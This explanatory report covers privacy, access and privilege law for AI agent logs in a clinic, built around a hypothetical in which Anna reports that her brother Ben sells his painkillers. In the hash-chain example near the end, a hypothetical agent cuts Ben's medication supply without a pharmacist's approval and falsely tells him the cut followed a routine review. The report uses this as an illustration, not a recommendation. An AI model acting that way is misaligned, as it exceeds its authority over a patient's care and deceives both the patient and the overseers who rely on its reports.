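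If Ben has been violent towards Anna, both grounds could apply. If she faces a bitter family quarrel, only the second could apply, and a professional would have to explain why the harm would be substantial. The second ground is also the flatmate's main protection in the example where Anna names him as a buyer, because the clinic promised him nothing.

According to HHS's *Under what circumstances may a covered entity deny an individual's request*, a clinic may not refuse a patient's request merely because danger is possible, or because it fears the patient will be upset or will not understand the record. The clinic also may not refuse because of Ben's reason for asking, such as preparing a complaint.

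The agent cannot make either judgment, because the rule requires a licensed professional to make it. The agent could point a nurse to the passages that mention another person. A tool that automatically removes every name would not meet the requirement, since no professional would have considered whether anyone faced harm.

Ben can have a refusal on these two grounds reviewed by a second licensed professional. The clinic chooses the reviewer, who must have played no part in the refusal, and it has to follow the reviewer's decision.

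| Ground for refusal | Who decides? | Right to a review? | Could it cover Anna's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of confidentiality to a source | The clinic | No | Yes, if the clinic made a promise, even an implied one |
| Danger to life or physical safety | A licensed professional | Yes | Yes, if violence is reasonably likely |
| Substantial harm to a person mentioned | A licensed professional | Yes | Yes, if the harm to Anna would be substantial |
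| Psychotherapy notes | The clinic | No | No |
| Material prepared for legal proceedings | The clinic | No | Not the original message, though it could cover the clinic's notes on a lawsuit |

This arrangement gives clinics an incentive to rely on the promise even when Anna is in real danger, because they then need neither a professional's judgment nor a second opinion. The clinic should record every ground that it believes applies, and an auditor should check whether its refusals always cite the ground that isn't subject to review.

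Psychotherapy notes are only those that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the patient's record. They exclude information about prescribing or monitoring medicines. Anna's chat fails every part of this definition. Logs from a counselling chatbot would probably fail too, because no professional wrote them. Private notes that a therapist drafts with AI might still qualify, but not if the software files the draft in the main record. The next section covers the separate question of whether privilege would prevent a court from obtaining such a conversation.

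### What the clinic still has to hand over

When a ground for withholding applies to only part of a record, the clinic must release the rest as far as possible. For example, the agent's memory records that Anna, who wants to stay anonymous, reports that her brother Ben sells his painkillers. The clinic could black out everything except "Ben sells his painkillers". Redacting a reasoning trace is harder, because a single sentence may weigh the accusation against the fact that it came from his sister.

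Ben is entitled to the existing record, so the clinic can send him a summary instead only if he agrees in advance. HHS says that a clinic need not create explanations that do not already exist. An American patient could therefore receive pages of a redacted log with no account of why his supply fell. EU law has almost the opposite emphasis for automated decisions, since the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* wanted an intelligible explanation rather than a detailed technical record. A clinic that wants Ben to understand the decision should send him the pages with a letter like the one in the previous section.

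Like a European clinic, an American one need only produce the same information once. But HHS's commentary treats a summary as different from the document it summarises, so Anna's message, the fact the model extracted, and the session summary are three separate items. Comparing them could show Ben whether the software had recorded a suspicion as a fact.

A refusal must be in writing and in plain language, and must give its basis. If Anna is the only plausible source, a letter that cites a confidential source can expose her even if it repeats nothing she said.

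### Rules against blocking health information

Separate federal rules, based on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, forbid "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. They apply to healthcare providers, developers of certified health software and networks that exchange records.

The information-blocking rules change little for Ben. *Understanding Electronic Health Information (EHI)*, a federal guide, uses the designated record set to define the information they cover, excluding psychotherapy notes and material prepared for legal proceedings. If the reasoning trace is in that set, the rules normally cover it too. eCFR's *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests* also lets a clinic refuse a patient's request on HIPAA's unreviewable grounds, which include protecting a confidential source.

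The clinic must meet stricter conditions if it refuses access in order to prevent harm. A licensed professional who has treated Ben must judge the risk in his individual case. The clinic may withhold only what it must to reduce that risk, and Ben keeps any right he has to a review.

Anna's request for secrecy does not by itself allow the clinic to withhold information from Ben. One exception lets a clinic honour a person's request not to share their information, and it could cover Anna, because its definition includes anyone the information is about. But *If an individual requests that their EHI not be disclosed*, a federal guidance page, explains that the exception does not apply where the law requires disclosure. The law requires the clinic to give Ben his information unless one of HIPAA's own grounds for withholding it applies.

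Another exception covers information that a clinic cannot clearly separate from information it may withhold, provided the clinic explains this in writing within ten business days. A clinic with badly designed logs could be tempted to rely on it, because a trace that mixes Ben's details with Anna's might qualify. But the exception only protects the clinic from an accusation of information blocking, and HIPAA still requires it to release what it can.

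The rules may eventually cover AI agents more directly. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes a proposal to state that "access" and "use" include access and use by autonomous AI systems. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the October final rule put off decisions on information blocking. If the government adopts the proposal later, Ben could more easily insist that his own agent collect his records. That agent could also compare every entry for clues to who reported him, so a clinic should not assume he will miss them in a long log.

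### Records that patients see without asking

In England, a patient may not need to ask for the record, because most GP practices now let patients see new entries through the NHS App. If the agent wrote "family report" in Ben's GP record, he could read it on his phone the same day, before anyone had weighed his interests against Anna's.

NHS England therefore tells practices to check for confidential information about other people and hide it from the patient's online view. Clinicians can still see a hidden entry. For an AI agent, this check has to happen when it writes the entry. If a reason comes from someone else's chat, the software should hide the entry until a person has reviewed it, and remind that person so that it does not stay hidden for good.

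If a patient formally requests their health data, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a UK organisation to withhold it where disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm to the physical or mental health of the patient or anyone else. An organisation that is not a health professional must first get an opinion from one. The exemption protects patients from psychological harm, which HIPAA's danger ground does not. The Act's separate test for information about other people, described in the previous section, gives little protection to clinicians who contributed to the record as part of their job. American and British law therefore both treat a doctor's professional opinion differently from what a sister said in confidence.

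The main EU case on medical records is *FT* (2023), case C-307/22, the dispute with a dentist mentioned in the previous section. The EU's court ruled that the first copy must be free, and that the patient could have complete copies of the documents in his file if he needed them to understand the data and check that they were accurate and complete. It said the copy must include data such as diagnoses, test results, doctors' opinions and details of treatment.

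An AI agent's assessment that Ben may be selling his medicine is much like a doctor's opinion. *FT* therefore makes it harder for a European clinic to insist on giving Ben a rewritten extract if he wants to check the original entry. The ruling left in place the general balancing test for other people's rights, so the clinic can still leave out Anna's name, but it should not withhold the rest of the document just for convenience.

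### How often shared records expose a confidence

The most useful figures concern teenagers, who may tell a doctor things they do not want their parents to read. In *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content in Adolescent Clinical Notes*, Rabbani and colleagues (2023) had people label 1,200 outpatient notes and found that about 21% contained confidential content.

Hiding such notes from parents' own accounts does not solve the problem if the parents use the teenager's account. Ip and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, used software to look for signs that parents had written the messages sent from teenagers' accounts at three children's hospitals. They estimated that parents had used 64% to 76% of the accounts that had sent messages. The estimate excluded accounts that had never sent a message,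 so the share among all teenagers could differ.

Neither study counted relatives' reports about adult patients, and a teenager's notes are probably more likely than Ben's to contain a secret. But the finding about shared accounts matters for Anna. Her message may be visible in her own patient account, which Ben may be able to open if he has ever helped her with her phone. He could then read the message even if the clinic protects his own file. The clinic should therefore keep reports about other people out of the message history that the assistant displays.

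Rabbani and colleagues also trained software to find the confidential passages. In a later set of 240 notes, when a note with confidential content was paired with one without, the software ranked the first as riskier about 88% of the time. The hospital used it to choose which notes its reviewers should read first and to highlight sentences likely to be confidential, which was faster than reading everything. That is a sensible use for a tool of this accuracy, but if the clinic let it release notes without a human check, any confidences it missed would go straight to the patient or a parent. Newer language models may do better, but a clinic should test them on reports like Anna's, which may contain none of the words about sex or drugs that make a teenager's secret easier to recognise.

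### AI note-takers and relatives in the room

An AI note-taker, often called an ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. If Anna comes with Ben to his appointment, it records her too. The clinic may then hold a recording of her voice, a transcript and a note, and these may include details of her own health.

Anything Anna says in front of Ben is not a secret from him. The difficult case is when she tells the doctor about the tablets while Ben is out of the room giving a urine sample. A doctor taking notes by hand would probably realise that this needed to be handled separately. A scribe that is still recording may put it in the same note as everything else, and could even attribute it to Ben, who would then appear to have confessed. The doctor needs an easy way to pause the recording, and should check who said what before signing the note.

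Researchers have mostly measured whether these tools save doctors time and reduce burnout, so there is little evidence on how often they record what relatives say in confidence or mix up speakers. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without his consent and that his notes falsely stated he had agreed. If that is true, an auditor who relied on the notes would have found nothing wrong. Relatives' consent is even easier to overlook, because a consent form may be addressed only to the patient.

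The final note is part of Ben's designated record set. It is less certain that the recording and transcript are, for the same reasons as with a reasoning trace. Deleting both soon after the doctor has checked the note protects Anna, but it removes the best evidence of what she said if Ben later disputes it.

### When someone is in danger

So far the clinic has mostly been deciding what it may keep from Ben, but sometimes a clinician has to reveal a confidence to protect someone. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of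 violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Many US states require mental health professionals to act on certain threats, while others only permit it, and not all of these laws cover pharmacists or family doctors. HIPAA does not create a duty to warn, but according to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Info Related to Mental Health*, it allows providers to disclose information when there is a serious and imminent threat of harm to the patient or others. In the UK, the General Medical Council tells doctors to disclose promptly if silence would leave people exposed to a risk serious enough to outweigh confidentiality.

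Anna's original report would probably not meet the American standard. Selling painkillers can kill someone, but her message does not identify a buyer or suggest that anyone is in immediate danger. If she had written instead that Ben had taken all his tablets an hour ago, the clinic would have to get help to him, even if the ambulance crew's questions made it obvious who had called.

These rules were written for people, and an AI assistant has no professional licence to lose. The duty stays with the clinic and its clinicians, who would be unwise to argue that nobody had read the message. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, and a court might reason similarly about a clinic that invited patients to write to it and then left a threat unread. Consumer chatbots usually operate without a clinician. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its human reviewers could refer imminent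 threats against other people to the police.

The clinic's software should send possible emergencies to a named clinician on duty, with the patient's exact words and enough of the conversation to understand them. The assistant should also tell the patient to call the emergency services, in case the clinician does not see the alert in time. Suppose that patients send 10,000 messages a month, that two contain a real threat, and that the software catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The clinician would read about 102 messages a month, or three or four a day, to find the two real threats. That is manageable, but at a false alarm rate of 10% the clinician would read about 1,000 a month, and tired staff would start to miss real threats.

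The person in danger may be Anna herself. If Ben tells the assistant that he will hurt whoever reported him, the clinician has to know whom to warn, and her name is in the sealed entry. At least one person on duty must be able to open that entry immediately, including at night and at weekends, and the software should record who did so and why.

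## Responding to courts, litigants and the police

Suppose the clinic's letter does not satisfy Ben, and he sues over the weeks he spent in pain. His lawyer demands every log that mentions him. In discovery, which comes before an American civil trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant material. Either side can also send an outsider a subpoena, a demand that a court can enforce. The HIPAA exception that lets the clinic hide a confidential source applies only when a patient asks for his own records. If a court orders the clinic to produce Anna's message, HIPAA allows the clinic to hand it over with her name on it.

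The clinic would need a privilege to keep the message out of the case altogether. A privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of evidence, and few of the things people say in confidence are covered by one.

### What privilege covers

The best-known privilege protects people who consult lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) gives the usual American test. The communication must have been between a client and a lawyer, they must have meant it to be confidential and kept it so, and its purpose must have been legal advice.

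The privilege covers what Ben and his lawyer said to each other, but not the facts they discussed. If Ben had told his lawyer that he sold tablets, the clinic could not ask about that conversation, but it could ask Ben under oath whether he had sold any. The privilege belongs to Ben, so his lawyer cannot waive it, or give it up, against his wishes. Ben would usually waive it himself if he told an outsider what he and the lawyer had discussed. He would have no privilege if he had asked the lawyer for help in committing a crime.

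A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. This protection is harder to lose, because sharing the notes with a consultant does not normally end it, though showing them to the opponent does. But it is weaker, because a court may order disclosure if the opponent badly needs the facts in the notes and cannot reasonably get them elsewhere.

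US federal courts have recognised a privilege for therapy since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man dead, and his family wanted the notes from her counselling sessions with a social worker. A lower court had said that judges should weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this because patients would not know in advance whether their words would stay private. The privilege belongs to the patient, who often loses it by suing over their own mental state.

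Federal courts recognise no general privilege for other doctors. Most states have one, but it usually covers only what a doctor learns in order to treat the patient. Anna was moving an appointment and reporting her brother, so it probably doesn't cover her message. Ben might have a privilege over his own treatment records, but he gives up much of it by suing over that treatment. Ben's lawyer can therefore probably get Anna's message.

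English law has a closer precedent for Anna's position. In *D v NSPCC* (1977), someone falsely told a children's charity that a mother was beating her baby. The mother sued and demanded the informant's name. The House of Lords let the charity withhold it, reasoning that child protection depends on informants, much as policing does. The judges said that a promise of confidentiality was not enough by itself. Unlike the charity, an ordinary clinic has no legal powers to bring child protection cases, so it would have to show that the public has a comparable interest in relatives' warnings.

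### Heppner's conversations with Claude

Some people now prepare for a lawsuit by talking to a chatbot, and courts disagree about whether an opponent can read those conversations. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was their target, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, though his lawyers had not asked him to. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and took about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the court ruled.

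Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February 2026. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Heppner also had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect his chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question. Rakoff decided that Heppner was not seeking it from Claude, which disclaims giving any, and that sending the documents to his lawyers later could not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in advice from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege over that advice.

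The work product claim failed because no lawyer had prepared the documents or asked for them, and they did not show the defence lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier New York decision that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction.

The ruling may not apply to a law firm's own AI agent. Rakoff noted that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their assistant, as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help with a client's finances. Heppner used Claude under a consumer privacy policy. According to *Still in the Blast Zone*, by the law firm Ward and Smith, neither *Heppner* nor the Michigan ruling from the same day decides what happens when a business contract forbids training on the data and restricts disclosure.

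### Rulings that protected ChatGPT conversations

In the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026), Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand, mainly because federal civil rules protect what a party prepares for trial. Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because she had not disclosed the material to Gilbarco or in a way likely to reach the company. Patti added that chatbots are "tools, not persons". The same order required Warner to sign releases for records from two therapists and a doctor, so it protected her chatbot conversations about the lawsuit more than some of her medical records.

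In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell reached a similar result for another man without a lawyer. The judge observed that email also passes through other companies' computers, yet nobody thinks using it forfeits all privacy. But the judge still required Morgan to name any AI tool he had given the company's confidential documents, because the company needed to know where they had gone. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a third ruling, in *Tate Group v. Legacy*. The judge read the plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations privately and upheld most of its claim that they were protected, but ordered it to hand over some pages that did not qualify, along with any discovery material it had given to ChatGPT.

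These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because work product protection is harder to lose than lawyer-client privilege. *Heppner* could be right about privilege and *Warner* about work product. They still disagree over whether people can claim work product protection for material they prepared without a lawyer asking for it. The civil rule mentions parties as well as their representatives, which supports *Warner*, at least outside criminal cases.

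None of this would protect the clinic's original logs, because its agent wrote them to manage prescriptions, months before anyone thought of suing. If the clinic's lawyers later ask a pharmacist to analyse the logs for Ben's lawsuit, that analysis may be work product, but the logs are not. Patti made the same distinction when he protected two internal investigations because the company had carried them out in anticipation of litigation rather than in the ordinary course of business.

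Having no log can also hurt a party. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge treated the prompts used to choose documents for an expert witness as part of the basis for the expert's opinions. The side that hired the expert had to disclose the prompts, but nobody had kept a complete record. A clinic that wants to use an AI analysis in court should therefore keep its prompts and leave Anna's name out of them.

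### Proposals for an AI privilege

The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) was a one-sentence proposal to make a person's communication with an AI privileged whenever seeking the same advice from a human professional would have been. In *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*, Sievers (2026) reports the sponsor's argument that people get good medical and legal advice only if they can speak frankly, including about their own wrongdoing. This is the traditional reason for privilege, and it applies to anyone who asks a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. A House committee approved the bill 6–0, but according to BillTrack50 (2026), it stalled in a Senate committee in March and died in June.

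The argument against a privilege for chatbot conversations, which Rakoff takes from the legal scholar Ira Robbins, is that every recognised privilege protects a trusting human relationship. Lawyers owe their clients duties, and the profession can discipline them. This objection has some force, because a privilege comes with obligations that nobody has yet imposed on chatbots. But it does not explain why someone who confides the same facts in a chatbot for the same purpose should have no protection at all. A legislature could impose those obligations first, for example by banning training on privileged chats and limiting who may read them.

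A privilege could also keep evidence from people a chatbot has harmed. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and victims' families are now suing OpenAI, and a central issue is how ChatGPT answered the shooter, who had described mental health problems. If those conversations were privileged like those with a therapist, the plaintiffs might struggle to obtain their main evidence.

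The Arizona bill would not have helped Anna, who was giving information rather than asking for advice. It also would not have given Ben a say over a chat in which someone else described him, because privilege belongs to the person who consults the professional, not to the people they talk about.

Technology may offer some protection. In the second part of the study cited earlier, published in June 2026, Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May, which prevents the company from reading a user's conversation with its AI. A company cannot easily hand over conversations it cannot read. The clinic could not use such a mode for Anna's report, though, because a pharmacist has to read it and an auditor may have to check it. A court can order the clinic to produce any record it can open.

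### When the secret belongs to an outsider

Suppose a law firm uses one AI agent for all its clients. Carla, who owns a bakery, asks the firm to renew her lease. The agent searches the firm's files for her street and finds a note from another client, Marek, who is secretly planning to buy the whole block. It uses the note when it drafts advice for Carla. A year later, she sues the firm over that advice and demands the agent's log.

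Carla can give up her own privilege, but not Marek's. The firm cannot give up his privilege against his wishes, and has to claim it for him. It should also tell him, which is difficult because it owes Carla confidentiality about her lease. Marek needs a separate lawyer because the firm has its own interest in the log, where his note may show why the advice was good or bad. The firm could have avoided these problems by stopping the agent from searching one client's files while working for another.

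If Marek's claim is valid, the court cannot override it merely because Carla needs the evidence. Anna is in a weaker position because her message is confidential but not privileged, and the judge can weigh her safety against Ben's need for the message. Both depend on someone raising their interests with the court, since neither is a party to the lawsuit or knows what the log contains.

**Notice to the person affected.** HIPAA lets a clinic answer a lawyer's demand without a court order if it receives satisfactory assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order. In Ben's lawsuit, the lawyer might treat Ben as the only patient concerned and not notify Anna. The clinic should write to her itself, through a channel Ben cannot see, and tell her the deadline and how to object. It should also ask the court to let her object without revealing her name to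 Ben.

*Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001) offers a useful model. A company wanted to identify people who had criticised it anonymously on an internet message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that the company must first try to notify them, give them time to respond, specify the statements it objects to and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. The court refused to let the company identify one critic because the company had not shown that his posts harmed it. The case rests on free speech, so it does not directly cover Anna's message to a clinic. But a judge could sensibly ask Ben for some evidence that the report was false, or that her name matters to his claim, before ordering the clinic to reveal it.

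**Private inspection.** Judges can read disputed material privately before deciding whether the other side may see it, as they did in *Warner* and *Tate Group*. In *Warner*, the plaintiff asked the judge to inspect the company's two investigation reports. The judge kept them sealed, partly because the plaintiff already had the names of the people interviewed and could have questioned them. Ben could not do the same if the clinic withheld Anna's name. The clinic can help by giving the judge a short index of the log that marks each passage about someone else and explains the danger to that person.

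**Protective orders.** A protective order restricts who may see material and what they may do with it. In Ben's case, it could let his lawyer read Anna's message but forbid the lawyer to tell him who wrote it. That would protect Anna, but it would also stop the lawyer from asking Ben why his sister might lie, which is the most useful question to ask him.

An order should also cover the lawyers' own AI tools, which could otherwise create another log of Anna's message. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI system unless the provider's contract prohibits training on the information, restricts passing it on and lets the user have it deleted. The judge recognised that this would exclude most cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Justin Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban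 on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes a similar order that barred the use of tools without such protections on any discovery material in that case.

Protection often weakens once a party files the material with the court, because the public normally has access to court records. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI asked a California court to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, apart from narrow redactions, and ordered their release on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge refused partly because no person or organisation in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. That reasoning is fair to a government that knew about the case and opposed secrecy, but much less fair to a private person who does not know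 that a log mentions them.

**Separate review teams.** When police seize a whole archive, prosecutors sometimes appoint a team with no role in the case to remove privileged material before the investigators read the rest. This can also fail to protect people outside the case. In 2019, federal agents investigating a Baltimore lawyer took tens of thousands of emails from his firm, nearly all unrelated to the client they were interested in. Some concerned other clients under investigation by the same prosecutors' office, which planned to staff the review team itself. A federal appeals court stopped it and gave the job to a magistrate judge. If police seize a law firm's agent logs, the firm should ask for a judge or an independent lawyer to review them, because a team from the prosecutors' office may be reading about people that office is investigating.

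**Agreements to return material.** Someone who hands over a log of several thousand pages may easily miss one of Marek's sentences. Under the federal civil rules, a party that discloses privileged material by mistake can notify the recipient, who must then return, set aside or destroy it and may not use it until the court rules. A judge can also order in advance that disclosure in the lawsuit does not waive privilege, and that order binds other American courts. An agreement without a court order binds only the parties who made it. These rules cover privilege and work product, so they would help Marek but not Anna. For her, the clinic has to ask for a protective order that extends the duty to return material to confidences from people outside the case, though Ben would still know any name he had already read.

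If an operator shows its regulator a lawyer's report on what went wrong with its agent, most American courts would let private litigants demand the report too. Columbia/HCA, a hospital company, gave audits of its billing to the Justice Department under a confidentiality agreement, but a federal appeals court held in 2002 that the company had waived its privilege. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can share privileged material with their supervisors without losing protection against others. English courts are more willing to accept that a document disclosed for one purpose stays privileged for other purposes.

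The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American clinics a partial alternative. It protects analyses that a clinic prepares for a registered patient safety organisation, which studies medical errors. The clinic's study of how its agent treats relatives' reports could qualify, but Anna's original message and Ben's medical record would not.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

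In the copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, the chat records involved far too many people outside the case for a judge to consider each one. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations to see how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million and later proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. The National Law Review reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

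OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant to the publishers' claims that ChatGPT had copied their work, and said that the publishers accepted this. If so, fewer than 2,000 were directly relevant. Wang, however, reasoned that even conversations containing no copied work could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

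Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, bringing the total to 108 million. Christakis refers to "a further 108 million" conversations "in all", which probably means this total rather than 108 million more than the first 20 million.

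The first sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that it left out business and education accounts and customers who reach OpenAI's models through their own software, so it would not have included a clinic's AI assistant. It also excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI removed identifying details before handing over the chats, and a confidentiality order restricts how the publishers can use the rest. Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thorough the removal was. A later section covers how well these removal methods work.

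The users had almost no say. In June 2025, Wang refused to let one of them join the case to oppose an earlier order that made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted. After that, OpenAI made most of the arguments for their privacy, although it had its own reasons to resist. Stein upheld Wang's weighing of privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Rakoff quotes Stein's view that users had voluntarily disclosed the conversations to OpenAI. That reasoning does not apply to people whom users wrote about, because they disclosed nothing to OpenAI.

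A clinic could face a smaller version of this dispute. If Ben claimed that the agent routinely cut patients' medicine after unconfirmed accusations, he would need logs about other patients to prove it. The clinic should offer a sample and a way to filter it at the same time, to avoid OpenAI's mistake of proposing its filter too late. For Ben's claim, event data and structured reasons from a few hundred renewals might be enough, and the judge could inspect the messages behind any that looked suspicious.

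### Warrants and reports to the police

Police can obtain chatbot records as they obtain other companies' records, by subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what they want. Christakis notes that they can also ask a company to preserve data while they apply, which keeps chats the user thought were deleted. Often police need none of these, because people let them search their phones. The technology site TechSpot, retelling a *Washington Post* review, quotes a defence lawyer who says most people agree when officers ask. A Missouri student agreed, and the officers found messages in which he had asked ChatGPT about cars he had smashed. If Anna lets an officer look through her phone, the officer may find her report about Ben still in the clinic's app.

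Christakis also describes a newer kind of demand, the reverse-prompt warrant, which police use to make a company identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. It resembles a geofence warrant, which covers every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Suppose a detective investigating overdoses asked the clinic for every patient who had written about selling painkillers. The search would identify Anna, who has done nothing wrong, and through her Ben, whose guilt nobody has established. The clinic should have a lawyer challenge a demand that broad, or at least ask the court to make the police justify each name.

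Companies also report users to the police on their own initiative. US law lets communications providers disclose messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Christakis points out that lawmakers wrote this rule for email and messaging, and that the public cannot see the companies' criteria, how many reports they make or how often those reports are wrong. It is also uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act, which contains the rule, applies to chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it did, leaving the question open.

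Reporting a user to the police can be a mistake, and so can staying silent. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats. These cases do not show how many reports lead officers to someone harmless. Christakis also cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg to show what is at stake.

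A report based on Anna's message would be riskier than one based on a user's own threats, because she is describing someone else and may be wrong. Unless there is an emergency, a pharmacist should investigate before anyone calls the police. The clinic should decide in advance how its staff will respond to each kind of demand. This table is a starting point for American clinics, though state law may be stricter.

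| What arrives | What the clinic can disclose | What it should do for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's subpoena with no judge's order | Relevant records, once HIPAA's conditions on notice or a protective order are met | Notify her, and object or seek a protective order before the deadline |
| A court order | Only what the order expressly covers | Ask the judge to inspect the sealed entry first |
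| A search warrant | Whatever the warrant covers, without obstructing the officers | Call a lawyer, ask for separate handling of the sealed entry and record what the officers take |
| An informal request from the police | Usually nothing from the chat logs | Ask for a warrant or court order |
| A serious and imminent threat | What is needed to prevent the harm | Let the clinician on duty decide, and record the reasons |

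The clinic should notify Anna after a warrant too, unless a court forbids it or telling her would endanger someone. It must also suspend deletion of relevant records as soon as it expects a lawsuit, even if it promised in the notice she saw that her message would be gone after 12 months, so the notice should state this exception.

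## Storing the record so that parts can be erased and tampering still shows

Once Ben's case is over, Anna may ask the clinic to erase her message. A clinic that wanted to hide why it had cut his supply would delete the same message. People trust an audit trail because nobody can change it unnoticed, so the clinic needs to be able to erase her message while keeping the rest of the record checkable and showing that something was deleted.

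### Anna's right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased on any of six grounds, and three might help Anna. The clinic may no longer need her message, for example because a pharmacist has dismissed the accusation. She may have successfully objected to its use. Or the clinic may have used it unlawfully, which she could argue if nobody had told her that a remark she made while moving an appointment might affect Ben's care.

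The right has five exceptions. Two let the clinic keep the message to comply with a legal duty, such as a national law on medical records, or to bring or defend legal claims. The others cover free expression, public health, and archiving or research. Because each exception applies only as far as necessary, Ben's lawsuit may justify keeping one copy, but probably not all 24. Ben also has a right to erasure, which he might use to remove a false accusation. If he needs the accusation as evidence, though, the clinic should refuse Anna's request until his claim is over. HIPAA has no comparable right, so an American clinic would use the methods below mainly to follow its own deletion schedule.

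The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. For its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations on how they handle erasure requests. They found that organisations were inconsistent in deleting data from backups, and that some had anonymised data ineffectively instead of deleting it. A clinic that only replaced Anna's name with a code would risk the same criticism.

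### A hash chain for Ben's case

In a hash chain, the software first computes a digest of each entry's content, which is simply the content's hash. It then computes a second hash that ties the entry to the one before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, *dᵢ*)

H is the hash function, *i* is the entry's number, *dᵢ* is the digest of its content and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's chain hash. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, *h₀*. The table shows a chain for Ben's renewal. Its hashes are invented and cut to four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

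| Entry | Content | Digest | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent retrieved Anna's report from its memory | *d₁* = 5b1e | *h₁* = H(*h₀*, 1, 5b1e) = 91c4 |
| 2 | The agent cut Ben's supply from 28 days to 7, and no pharmacist approved it | *d₂* = e07a | *h₂* = H(91c4, 2, e07a) = 3fd8 |
| 3 | The agent told Ben that the change followed a routine review | *d₃* = 26b9 | *h₃* = H(3fd8, 3, 26b9) = a752 |

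Suppose that after Ben complains, a manager changes entry 2 to say that a pharmacist approved the cut. The digest of the new text is 7c15, and H(91c4, 2, 7c15) doesn't equal the recorded value, 3fd8. If the manager replaces 3fd8 with the new value, entry 3 stops matching, because the software computed a752 from 3fd8.

A manager with full access to the database could recompute entry 3 as well, and the chain would again look sound. Someone outside the clinic's control therefore has to hold a copy of the latest chain hash. If a timestamping company received a752 on the night of the decision, comparing that value with the end of the rewritten chain would reveal the change. The manager could still rewrite anything added since the last copy went out, so a clinic that sends one every night leaves up to a day's entries unprotected.

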